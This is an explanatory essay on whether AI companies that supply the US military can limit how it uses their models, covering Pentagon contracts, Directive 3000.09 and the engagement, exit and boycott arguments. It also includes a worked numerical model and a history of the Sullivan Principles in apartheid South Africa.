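# Does supplying militaries let AI companies shape how AI is used in war?

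## What AI companies sell to militaries and how they try to limit its use

Armed forces buy large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from the same companies that sell them to the public. The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

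Some AI companies stress the dangers of their own technology, and their leaders argue that a careful supplier can influence how a military uses it. This strategy, called engagement, means continuing to supply a customer while trying to change its conduct through contract terms, advice or pressure. Critics answer that supplying a customer makes it more capable and respectable but does little to change its conduct. They prefer exit, in which one supplier stops selling or never starts, or a boycott, in which many suppliers, buyers or investors together refuse to deal with the customer. Judging between these strategies requires knowing what the software does for a military and where anyone could limit its use.

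### What militaries use the models for

Much of the work militaries use AI for is clerical. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its 3 million staff, with a military version of Google's Gemini. It had 1.7 million users by the time ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*). A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the arrangement told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and routine, in personnel, logistics and contracting.

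Other uses are closer to combat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help people who defend computer networks.

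The clearest public example of intelligence work is the Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the data analytics company Palantir. Maven searches satellite and drone imagery, sensor readings, social media and commercial data for people and objects of interest. Claude runs inside Maven, where the military has used it to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios, according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a US legal institute. In the 2026 war on Iran, AI reportedly proposed hundreds of targets, located and ranked them, and assessed whether an attack would be legal. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war and that AI tools helped prioritize targets and build strike packages (the groupings of aircraft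 and weapons for an attack).

People disagree about how far to trust such output. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures are for image recognition two years ago, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. The Center also has a more relevant worry, that a commander in a hurry may accept a language model's errors because they are written in fluent, persuasive prose.

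### How the models reach the user

A developer can sell directly to the military, as Google, OpenAI and xAI do on GenAI.mil, or a contractor can build the developer's model into its own product, as Palantir did with Claude. Either way, the model may run on an unclassified or a classified government cloud. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified information, while Level 6 is for classified data and Level 7 is for top secret or otherwise critical material.

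Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks first, through Palantir. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight more companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that these companies will deploy their technology on the networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included because it had refused to drop two restrictions on Claude. The Pentagon had responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defence contracts.

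The route by which a model reaches a military determines what its developer can observe. A company that runs a model on its own servers processes every request and can keep records. On a military network, the customer controls the records, and the developer sees only what the customer or the contract allows. Even the unclassified military ChatGPT keeps its data inside the government's environment. When a contractor supplies the model, the developer may have no direct dealings with the unit that uses it.

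### The four places where a limit can sit

The law limits how militaries can use AI. The law of war, for example, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever software an officer has consulted. Courts and military prosecutors can enforce the law, and Congress can cut off money. But they must first learn of a breach, and in a classified programme, mostly only the people inside it and the few legislators the Pentagon briefs would know.

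The law also has many gaps. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, as Amodei pointed out. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no US statute prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the technology, exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

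**Military policy** consists of orders that a defence ministry gives itself, such as the Pentagon rule that senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before anyone builds them. The chain of command enforces these orders, and the department's own testers, lawyers and inspectors are best placed to notice a breach. The leaders who enforce a policy can also change it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Leaders can also weaken a policy without changing its text. The Brennan Center points out that the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

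A use restriction is a term in a contract or usage policy that forbids certain uses of a product. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, prohibits customers from designing weapons with Claude. Some companies also declare red lines, which are uses they will not allow under any contract. The supplier is responsible for enforcing these limits and can object, suspend the service, end the contract or sue.

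AI companies can have trouble finding out how militaries use their products. Press reports describe US forces using Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic asked the Pentagon about its use of the model. Anthropic probably wouldn't have needed to ask if it had full access to the records. The public knows even less. Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the eight agreements beyond the phrase about lawful use, and asked for the full text of each.

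"All lawful uses" is a contract standard that lets the customer do whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. If no statute addresses a use, as with autonomous weapons, the contract adds no restriction of its own.

The **safety stack** is the set of technical safeguards an AI company uses with its model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they run classifiers, smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier might block a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. These safeguards act immediately, without anyone having to discover a breach first, and at least the user sees the refusal.

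The software is limited because it checks one request at a time, with little information about the purpose. A request to match phone records against a list of addresses looks much the same in a lawful investigation as in mass surveillance. The safeguards also last only as long as the contract protects them. According to Amodei, the Pentagon insisted that suppliers remove theirs for the uses in dispute. A customer can also avoid the developer's safeguards by choosing an open model, which the developer releases for others to run. The customer can run the model on its own machines and retrain it, and the developer controls neither the safeguards nor the records. DefenseScoop quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in May 2026 that the department had deliberately signed up open-source providers alongside proprietary ones.

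### Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the policy that comes up most often in arguments over military AI. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A presidential memorandum ordered another update in June 2026.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person can step in and stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft, attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

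All of these weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, reasoning that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not to control of each shot. A commander who studies an area, decides to launch and then leaves the weapon to find its own targets can meet the standard.

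The directive also requires a review of the more autonomous systems. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before troops receive it, with a different under secretary replacing one of the first two. Before development, the officials verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further input. They also confirm that testing plans and a preliminary legal review are in place.

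Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", although Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

The directive bans nothing, but *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes how people on both sides misread it. Human Rights Watch, the campaign group, hailed the 2012 version as a moratorium, while some Pentagon officials took it for a bureaucratic barrier to building such weapons. Human Rights Watch later criticized the 2023 version, objecting that nobody has said what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who determines it, and that the rules do not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used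 armed drones. It also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. This may mean that the review is easy to avoid, or only that the Pentagon had no candidate weapon at the time.

The directive covers little of the business of companies that sell language models. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also allows software to find potential targets, point them out and rank them, as long as an operator makes the selection. If a model proposes targets and an officer approves them one by one, the weapon that strikes them remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and recommend attacks would fall under the current definitions.

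The officer's approval may be a weak safeguard. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli forces in Gaza did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under pressure to approve them quickly. A company's ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover this kind of use. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon, but models were already helping to choose targets.

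### What "shaping norms" can mean

A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect each other to follow, whether or not it is law. When a supplier's leaders say that working with a military lets them shape norms, they could mean any of four changes.

The smallest change a supplier can make to how a military uses AI is in a single contract, where the customer accepts a use restriction and keeps to it. On its own, that restriction binds only the two parties and ends with the contract. It comes closer to a norm if other companies write the same restriction into their own terms, so that the customer faces it whichever supplier it chooses. Warren's questions to Hegseth bear on this, since she asked whether all eight companies had signed identical language and whether any of them had received narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. A supplier might also change military policy, for instance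 by persuading the Pentagon to tighten Directive 3000.09, which would bind the department's staff whichever model they used. A change to the law would last longest, because a new defense secretary could not revoke it by memo.

Success at one of these levels does not imply success at another. A company can win a good clause and see its rivals sign without it, or lose its contract and still prompt a bill in Congress. Judging each case requires evidence of what limit the supplier set, who checked it and what the customer then did. It also requires evidence of what would probably have happened without the supplier, which depends largely on replaceability, the extent to which another company would have provided the same thing. The Pentagon has worked to make its suppliers replaceable. Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" when explaining the May 2026 agreements. Customers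 can also press suppliers over terms. Warren cited a press report that officials hoped those agreements would push Anthropic to give up its objections to "any lawful use".

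## The arguments for supplying, for leaving and for boycotting

Technology companies were debating whether to supply militaries years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2018 Google employees pressured the company into leaving a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. That autumn Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended supplying the military. He wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that a company that withdraws from the military market has less opportunity to join the public debate about responsible use. He later told Cheddar (2018), "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw."

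Smith was talking about persuading officials and legislators, and he announced no restrictions on use. Some AI companies now make the stronger claim that a supplier can also limit what the military does with the product.

### The argument for engagement

The current argument has four premises. American companies that stayed in apartheid South Africa relied on similar ones.

1. Militaries will use AI whatever any one company decides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March 2026 that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).
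2. A careful supplier can set limits that hold. OpenAI relies on its safety stack and on engineers with security clearances, as well as on its contract. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving personal views in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), argues that technical safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because surveillance on that scale takes a great many requests.
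3. One supplier's limits spread to its rivals and into policy. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company writes that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Barak hopes the publicity will lead the industry to track mass surveillance as a risk, as it already tracks biological weapons and cyberattacks.
4. When a careful supplier leaves, a less careful one takes over the work. Altman told employees that governments should work with companies that enforce safety standards rather than with companies that have fewer protections, CNN (2026) reported.

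There is good evidence that the US military will get AI from someone. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts. If no company would supply a government, it could still retrain an open model or build its own.

There is much less evidence that usage limits spread, because even Congress had not seen the text of the eight classified agreements when Warren wrote to Hegseth.

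The hope that limits will spread is also in tension with the fear of careless rivals. If limits do spread, the company that takes over will be nearly as careful as the one that left, and leaving will do little harm. Just before OpenAI's deal, Altman told staff that the company's main red lines were mass surveillance, autonomous lethal weapons and high-stakes decisions without a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). If OpenAI can enforce those red lines, Anthropic's departure did little harm. If xAI would have taken the work, the departure may have done a lot. A defender of engagement therefore has to say which rival would step in.

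Barak is a reluctant supporter who would prefer that AI companies work on science, health and education first, and that some other company do any military work. Barak also thinks the safeguards OpenAI builds will be a better test of the deal than the contract's wording. Some other AI safety researchers support engagement because they expect the US government to have a large say in how the world handles catastrophic risks from AI, and they want careful companies to have a working relationship with it.

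### The argument for exit

In April 2026, while Google was discussing classified work with the Pentagon, some of its employees wrote to oppose it. Refusing all such work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with harms such as mass surveillance, they argued, because misuse could otherwise happen "without our knowledge" (Quartz (2026) quotes the letter). They and other critics of supplying rely on these premises:

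1. Suppliers cannot reliably check or enforce the limits.
2. Revenue and dependence weaken a supplier's will to refuse.
3. Supplying makes the customer more capable and gives it legitimacy.
4. A credible refusal teaches other people more than a contract term does.

The best-documented argument is that suppliers struggle to enforce limits on how their AI is used. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that under an "any lawful use" standard the government usually decides, at the moment of use, what is lawful. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees must typically keep working and seek a remedy later, usually money. Many AI agreements with the Pentagon are reportedly "other transactions", more flexible deals outside the usual procurement rules, in which a supplier has only the remedies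 it negotiated. Ending the contract withdraws the technology but cannot reverse what the military has already done with it. If a contractor such as Palantir stands between the developer and the military, the developer may not hold the rights it needs to enforce its limits.

Tillipman thinks technical safeguards could do better, since they can block a request when a user makes it. But Hegseth's January 2026 memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A supplier whose safeguards refuse a lawful request may therefore end up in the same dispute as one whose contract forbids it. Fortune (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, accused the company of "window dressing" over its contract safeguards.

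The claim about revenue is harder to test. *Debate*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong about whether it is ethical to work at AI companies, includes an argument that money and social ties stop employees from thinking clearly and make useful options, such as a pause in AI development, unthinkable. The same could happen to a company with a large military contract. Yet Anthropic had such a contract and refused to drop its restrictions. Its case suggests that refusing can do a company more harm once it has started to supply, because the customer can retaliate.

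The legitimacy effect is the approval or cover that a customer gains from a respected supplier. A company known for caution may make a military programme look safer than it is, and journalists and legislators may then scrutinise it less. There is a little evidence for this. Barak remarked that Anthropic's earlier defence contract attracted relatively little attention, and CNN reported that some OpenAI employees resented seeing Anthropic treated as heroic after its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir had drawn little scrutiny. Both observations come from people at a competitor, and Anthropic's reputation may not be why its work received so little attention.

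After Anthropic's refusal, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting its position, and a boycott by ChatGPT users helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended its own agreement within days, which Tillipman attributes to this backlash. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours who sympathises with Anthropic, guesses that something like 90 percent of the technology industry came to oppose the government's use of the supply chain risk designation (Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*).

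These events are weaker evidence for never supplying. Anthropic's refusal made news partly because the military already relied on its model and officials wanted to keep it. A company that had never sold to the Pentagon would probably have got less attention for saying no. The events better fit a mixed strategy of supplying the military while being prepared to leave.

### Why complaints need a threat behind them

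The economist Albert Hirschman examined that mixed strategy in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people delay leaving and try complaining first. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they believe the person might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

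Hirschman also described a trap for people who stay in an organisation to prevent something worse. As its conduct deteriorates, they believe they are preventing more harm, so leaving seems less and less responsible. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. An AI company could reason the same way about every new military use it dislikes.

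*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder (2017)) restated the theory as a game between a citizen and a state. In the model, the state gives way to a complaint only if it depends on the citizen and the citizen has a credible option to leave. The model can also apply to a military and its supplier, and both conditions seemed to hold in February 2026. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said that the extent of the department's reliance on Claude came as a shock (Fortune (2026)), and Anthropic was willing to lose the contract, but the Pentagon still did not give way.

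One reason is that a military has more choices than the state in the model, which can only respond or ignore. The Pentagon punished the supplier and looked for others. The threat to leave was also mild. Amodei promised a smooth transition to another provider and offered to keep Claude available for as long as the department needed it. Wiblin adds that the contract already prevented Anthropic from cutting the military off suddenly. These promises protected soldiers during operations, but they also spared the military most of the immediate harm of losing Anthropic. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. If so, the company could not have chosen when to leave.

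### Boycott

A boycott differs from a lone exit because the military can't switch to another supplier. If every capable supplier refuses the same use, the military has to accept the limit, do without or build its own system. Hirschman saw a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because boycotters leave but promise to return if the organisation changes.

In a February 2026 letter, employees at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse what Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which could work only while each was unsure what the others would do. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported the letter, and nearly 900 employees eventually signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

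Companies may fail to refuse together even when each knows where the others stand. A company that refuses alone loses the contract and changes little, so each has reason to wait for the rest. The more rivals refuse, the more valuable the contract becomes to a company that accepts it. xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" before the employees wrote their letter, OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day Axios reported the letter, and Google followed. Coordination is also legally risky, because competitors that agree not to deal with a customer may be breaking American antitrust law. Employees, investors and users have more freedom to organise, but they do not control the product.

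A boycott that only some companies join can still slow the military down. Axios reported that people did not see xAI's Grok as a full replacement for Claude. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the annoyance of integrating another company's model into classified systems had kept the Pentagon from simply switching to a competitor. A delay of some months gives Congress, courts and the public time to act, but it achieves much less than a limit on use would.

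Governments can organise boycotts as well. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the threatened supply chain risk designation as a "secondary boycott", because it could force the Pentagon's contractors to cut ties with Anthropic (Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*). Eight of the ten largest US companies reportedly used Anthropic's products, so the government could threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than the Pentagon contract was worth.

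### When taking part in order to reduce harm is defensible

Some people object to supplying militaries even where it reduces harm, because they do not want to contribute to wrongdoing at all. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examine this concern in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They start from humanitarian work, where aid workers sometimes have to compromise with militias to reach patients.

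In a later summary, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They separate this from joint wrongdoing, in which each participant is a "co-principal" and bears full responsibility, like the lookout and the driver in a bank robbery. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives an example closer to AI, in which consultants customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The consultants in this example are co-principals in the tracking.

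This distinction creates a problem for engagement. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot, which an officer later misuses, is at most a contributor, while a company that tailors a model to a wrongful programme is much closer to being a co-principal. Engagement relies on the supplier's engineers working alongside the customer so that the supplier can notice misuse. That involvement also makes the supplier more responsible if the misuse goes ahead.

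Lepora and Goodin argue that blame for complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much the contribution matters and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Knowingly contributing is enough for some blame, so a supplier cannot clear itself by disapproving of what the customer does. If another company would have supplied the same model, the contribution matters less, but the supplier that provided it still contributed.

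Complicity can nevertheless be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong, while still wrong in itself, might be justified if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A company that uses this defence would need to show that its limits prevent serious harm and that it could not get the same result by lobbying for a law or joining a boycott. The first is hard to show on a classified network. A company needs no such defence if its customer does nothing wrong, so people who regard most military work as legitimate will see little complicity to excuse.

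### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let 100 be the amount of misuse if the military buys from a supplier with no limits. If a careful company stays, misuse is 100(1 + *d*)(1 − *pr*), where *d* is the fractional increase in misuse from the capability and legitimacy the company adds, *p* is the chance that its limits hold, and *r* is the share of misuse they stop when they hold. If the company leaves, misuse is 100*qs*, where *q* is the chance that another supplier replaces it and *s* is misuse with that replacement as a fraction of 100.

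If *d* is 0.1, *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.95, leaving gives 100 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5. If the limits stop half of all misuse when they hold, *r* is 0.5. Staying then gives 110 × 0.85 = 93.5 if the limits hold 30 percent of the time, which is worse than leaving, and 110 × 0.7 = 77 if they hold 60 percent of the time, which is better. Staying is better only when *pr* exceeds 1 − *qs*/(1 + *d*), which is about 0.22 here, so with *r* at 0.5 the limits have to hold about 45 percent of the time.

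The threshold depends heavily on what happens after the company leaves:

| If the company leaves | *q* | *s* | Misuse after leaving | Staying is better if *pr* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted rival is certain to replace it | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.09 |
| A nearly unrestricted rival probably replaces it | 0.9 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 0.22 |
| A rival with strong limits of its own probably replaces it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54 | 0.51 |
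| A boycott makes replacement unlikely | 0.3 | 0.95 | 28.5 | 0.74 |

So supplying is easiest to defend when the company cannot stop a careless rival from replacing it. Even then, its limits have to stop about 9 percent of misuse to make up for what the company adds. Under an effective boycott, a company that kept supplying would need far stronger limits than any supplier has yet shown it can enforce on a classified network.

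The model leaves out many things, most importantly the value of legitimate defence. Suppose the military's legitimate uses are worth 100 on the same scale and a replacement would serve them 90 percent as well. Leaving then preserves 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 of that value and loses 19. That loss is larger than the 8 points by which leaving beat staying when the limits held 30 percent of the time, so in that case staying is better whenever the legitimate uses are worth more than about 42. People may therefore agree about the limits but disagree about whether to supply a military because they disagree about how much good it does.

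The model also assumes no misuse when nobody replaces the company, although a military can misuse older software or open models. This makes leaving look better than it is. The model leaves out the public attention that a refusal can attract and the possibility that limits weaken over the years as a company comes to depend on the revenue, both of which would favour leaving. It also leaves out the spread of limits to rivals, which would favour staying.

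### What armed forces deserve and who should set the limits

Some people think the value of legitimate defence is reason enough for a company to supply a democracy's armed forces, even if it gains no influence by doing so. Smith wrote in 2018 that the people who defend the United States should have the nation's best technology, and pointed out that civilians in the executive branch, Congress and the courts control the military. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and OpenAI's explanation of its agreement opens with the military's need for strong models. The argument is only as strong as the civilian controls that Smith relied on, and it leaves open whether the supplier should attach conditions.

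Pentagon officials say that AI companies supplying the military should not restrict how it uses AI beyond what the law requires. Michael said in February 2026 that it is "not democratic" for a company to set policies beyond those Congress has passed, since rules are for Congress, the president and the agencies to make (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wanted them "tuned for military applications", and gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. In a speech that Tech Policy Press quotes, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

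Wiblin recounts that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether the military should answer to "elected leaders, or corporate executives". Luckey also argued that even a simple term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier with a say in those decisions has a say in government policy. Rozenshtein similarly argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions.

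Rozenshtein also argues that a future president should be able to drop xAI, for instance, if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He says that people who welcome Anthropic's restrictions because they distrust the present government should consider how they would feel about restrictions from a company whose values they dislike.

Wiblin replies that Luckey confuses two ideas. Democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but it does not require private companies to supply whatever the government wants on whatever terms it sets. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their tools as to favour letting the military use them however it wants. The poll does not settle who has authority, but it is evidence against the idea that restrictions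 go against public opinion.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if advances in AI are comparable to nuclear weapons, as Amodei has said, no government will tolerate a private company that controls such power and sets conditions on it. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin answered that a predictable reaction can still be wrong. The government's conduct also doesn't fit Thompson's theory well, because officials punished the company that had worked with them most actively and gave its rivals looser terms.

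The democratic objection has some force, but it counts more heavily against supplying than against leaving. A company that sells and then blocks certain requests takes part in military decisions, however good its reasons, while one that declines to sell leaves those decisions to the government. The objection is weaker if the government knowingly agreed to the restriction in a contract, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and can buy elsewhere when it changes its mind.

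Michael's appeal to Congress would also be more persuasive if Congress had decided which AI applications the military may pursue. According to Rozenshtein, Congress had imposed only limited reporting and governance requirements when the dispute began, and surveillance law was written before software could monitor millions of people at once. Rozenshtein wants Congress to specify which systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them, because if only one company refuses, the government will just use another supplier.

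Officials could also write limits into their own purchase contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends that governments use procurement to turn legal and policy goals into technical and contractual requirements before a system enters service. Elected leaders would then be accountable for the limits, and a company could not weaken them by leaving. The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction by issuing an instruction to put "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

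## The Sullivan Principles in South Africa, 1977 to 1994

AI companies have argued that a careful supplier does more good by staying. American companies made the same argument decades earlier about doing business in South Africa under apartheid. From 1948 to 1994, South African law classified people by race and reserved political power for whites. The government denied the vote to black Africans, who were 72 percent of the population. It assigned them "homelands" on 13 percent of the land and used passes to control their movement everywhere else. It kept many skilled jobs for white workers. Until 1979, the law excluded black workers from its definition of an employee, so companies did not have to bargain with their unions.

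In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, launched a voluntary code of conduct for American companies operating in South Africa. The Sullivan Principles governed how a company treated its own workers. Unlike the use restrictions that AI companies write, they did not limit what the police or army did with American vehicles, fuel and computers. Even so, few attempts at engagement have left a fuller record, because an outside firm graded the companies every year and both supporters and opponents of the code used the results.

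### How Sullivan came to write a code

Sullivan at first wanted the companies to leave South Africa. In 1962 he and other clergymen had led a consumer boycott that forced Philadelphia businesses to promise jobs to unemployed black residents. General Motors (GM), under pressure from activists to appoint black directors, invited him onto its board in 1971. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) describes his first meeting, where an Episcopal bishop proposed that GM withdraw from South Africa. It was the first such shareholder resolution at an American company. Sullivan sided with the bishop against management and spoke about the moral urgency of the issue, but the resolution won 1.29 percent of the shares voted.

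By 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded any company to leave South Africa, according to The Harvard Crimson. That year he visited the country, where American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged him to press for better working conditions instead. In January 1976 he invited the heads of IBM, GM and 17 other corporations to help him draft a code. Many executives resisted even this. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb, 2023), a history based on company letters and interviews with former workers, quotes one chief executive who refused to be "always sticking my nose into the business of other countries." GM and 11 other companies signed when Sullivan released the code on March 1, 1977.

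### The six principles and the later additions

The original text asked each company for:

1. Canteens, toilets and work areas that people of all races could share.
2. Fair employment practices that treated every worker equally.
3. The same pay for people whose work was equal or comparable.
4. Training to prepare black and other non-white workers, in substantial numbers, for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs.
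5. More black and other non-white people in management and supervision.
6. Better lives for employees outside work, in areas such as housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health.

A company could do all of this without breaking South African law. The code did not ask companies to ignore the rules that reserved jobs for whites, and it left out trade unions, apparently because several important companies would not accept a clause on them. Some signatories could meet part of the first principle by taking down signs. A month after the launch, Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan that it had removed the "whites only" signs from the toilets at all its mines and factories. One sign remained, on a women's toilet at the Johannesburg office, where the company had met resistance. Union Carbide thought the best way to keep the signs down was "to be quiet about it."

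Sullivan then tightened the code several times. In 1979 he asked companies to accept black workers' right to form unions or have unions represent them, and to support changes in the law so that migrant workers could live with their families. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* dates the union demand to 1984, but Webb quotes it from the signatories' report of October 1979.

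The largest change to the code came on December 12, 1984, when the signatories unanimously agreed to lobby the South African government against apartheid, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985). The new clause required them to "work to eliminate laws and customs which impede social and political justice", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986). For nearly eight years before that, the code had asked companies to reform their own plants, with little about the laws outside them. It had not asked them to press the government to change, which is what engagement usually promises.

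### How the grades worked

The executives who designed the reporting system meant to keep each company's answers private and publish one combined summary. Large investors wanted to know which companies were complying, so Arthur D. Little, the Massachusetts consulting firm that Sullivan had hired, began publishing a grade for each company.

Managers in South Africa first filled in a questionnaire. By 1984 it ran to 55 pages and more than 100 questions, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber 1984), a critical report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Outside accountants had to confirm the financial answers. Arthur D. Little then sorted the companies into categories. In its reports of the early 1980s, it rated the best companies "making good progress" and the next group "making progress", and said those in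 Category III needed "to become more active". Companies had two and a half weeks to contest their grades before publication.

Accountants checked much less than the grade appeared to cover. Seidman found that companies' auditors verified some payroll information, but that only the principle on life outside work rested entirely on verified data, because accountants could confirm how much a company had given to schools and clinics. Nobody outside the company confirmed its figures for job openings, trainees or black employees. Arthur D. Little did not do its own research on signatories' behaviour or ask unions or workers about it. The companies together paid about $18,000 a month for their own assessment. Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams, two business ethicists who worked closely with Sullivan's programme, later argued that the weak auditing had undermined its credibility. Reid Weedon, who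 ran the ratings, told Huber, "You're comparing apples and potatoes here," and said he knew of no way to make them foolproof.

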